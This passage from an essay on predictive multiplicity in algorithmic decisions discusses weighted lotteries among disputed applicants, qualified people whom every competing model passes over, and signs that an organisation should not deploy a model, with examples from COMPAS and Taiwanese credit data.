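The objection that a lottery ignores merit is weaker when the draw is limited to disputed applicants than when it includes everyone. If nine of 11 models support one person and six support another, the organisation can't honestly say that merit separates them. It can still be wrong about both. If all the models underrate a group, its members get low weights in every organisation's draw. Even so, a person with an independent 10% chance in each of ten draws has a 65% chance of at least one success, but would have no chance if all ten organisations made the same decision to refuse them.

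Accountability is harder with a lottery, because someone who loses a draw can't learn what to improve, and a dishonest official could repeat the draw until a friend won. The organisation can prevent repeated draws by publishing the entry rule and the weights in advance, letting an outside body supply the random number, and keeping a record of the single draw. It also has to justify who entered the draw, since chance explains why someone lost a fair draw but not why the entry rule excluded them.

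Jain and colleagues argue against relying on ordinary human inconsistency to vary decisions in place of an official lottery. Prejudice, they say, concentrates bad decisions on people from marginalised groups, whereas an organisation can set and check a lottery's odds.

The public may reject lotteries. A random outcome was the least popular remedy in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, although none of their scenarios included a weighted draw among people with similar claims. Jain and colleagues mention real lotteries used in such cases, for admission to public schools and medical schools and for the allocation of COVID-19 treatments. These examples show that institutions can run lotteries, but not that the people who lost were content.

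Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries. A court has no fixed number of acquittals to share out, and each defendant is entitled to a decision that doesn't depend on comparison with other cases.

### Qualified people whom every model passes over

*Allocation Multiplicity* argues that choosing one of the competing models at random for each decision may not be enough to get the benefits of a lottery. When there are more qualified people than places, many different selections are equally good, and the competing models may produce only a few of them. Suppose six equally qualified patients are competing for three places. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six. If one model picks patients A, B and C and another picks A, B and D, choosing between the models at random always gives places to A and B and never to E or F.

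The study shows the problem in a case study of healthcare allocation, where the competing models did not faithfully reflect the full range of equally good selections. If every model passes over a qualified patient, that patient's conflict ratio is zero, so a report on disagreement would present the exclusion as a firm result.

*Allocation Multiplicity* gives three explanations. First, researchers' methods find only some of the competing models. Second, organisations usually choose the people with the best scores, so even slight differences in score decide who gets a place. Third, biases in society can lead all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as high risk. Searching for more models would help only with the first problem. A lottery among everyone who meets a basic standard would help with the second, and would help some of the people affected by the third.

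The conclusion assumes that all qualified patients are equally good choices. If some would benefit much more than others, favouring them may be justified, and a lottery would lose some of that benefit. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as qualified before it can tell whether its models exclude people unfairly. It should base that standard on need or expected benefit, because the models' own scores would exclude the same patients again.

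### When not to deploy

Sometimes none of these remedies is good enough, and the organisation should keep its existing process or design a different one. One sign is that the system has to withhold most of its predictions. With random forests on COMPAS, a court that handled 10,000 defendants would pass about 5,400 to staff and use the model's predictions for the other 4,600. It would pay for a model, a set of alternative models and 1,800 hours of review, and about 1,090 of the predictions it used, almost a quarter, would still be wrong.

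The case against deployment is also strong when a mistake is serious and none of the remedies is suitable. In criminal justice, a lottery would be unfair, and releasing defendants by default could endanger other people. Human review helps little if the judge has no information beyond what the models used, or tends to follow their score. The case is similarly strong when an organisation can't staff the reviews, because its reviewers would have to approve cases without reading them properly.

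A model can also harm people when disagreement is low. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, and that its harms depend on the organisation and political setting in which it operates. If a benefits agency were using a model with almost no ambiguity to cut off payments to people who had no practical way to appeal, retraining the model 200 times would not reveal the problem.

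If the organisation doesn't deploy the model, caseworkers still have to make the decisions, and they may be slower, less consistent and more prejudiced than the model. Before choosing, the organisation could run the model silently for a few months while staff decide as usual, then compare the two on accuracy, consistency and differences between groups. In settings such as lending, the comparison will be incomplete because the organisation can't see what would have happened had it accepted the applicants it refused. A small trial that accepts some applicants at random could fill part of the gap.

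It could also deploy the model for favourable decisions only. A lender would automatically approve applicants who all the models predict will repay and have a person consider everyone else, so no applicant would be refused without human review. In the Taiwanese credit data, random forests with abstention automatically predicted default for only 3% to 4% of all card holders. Sending those cases to staff would add about 340 reviews per 10,000 people to the roughly 2,600 already needed because the models disagree.
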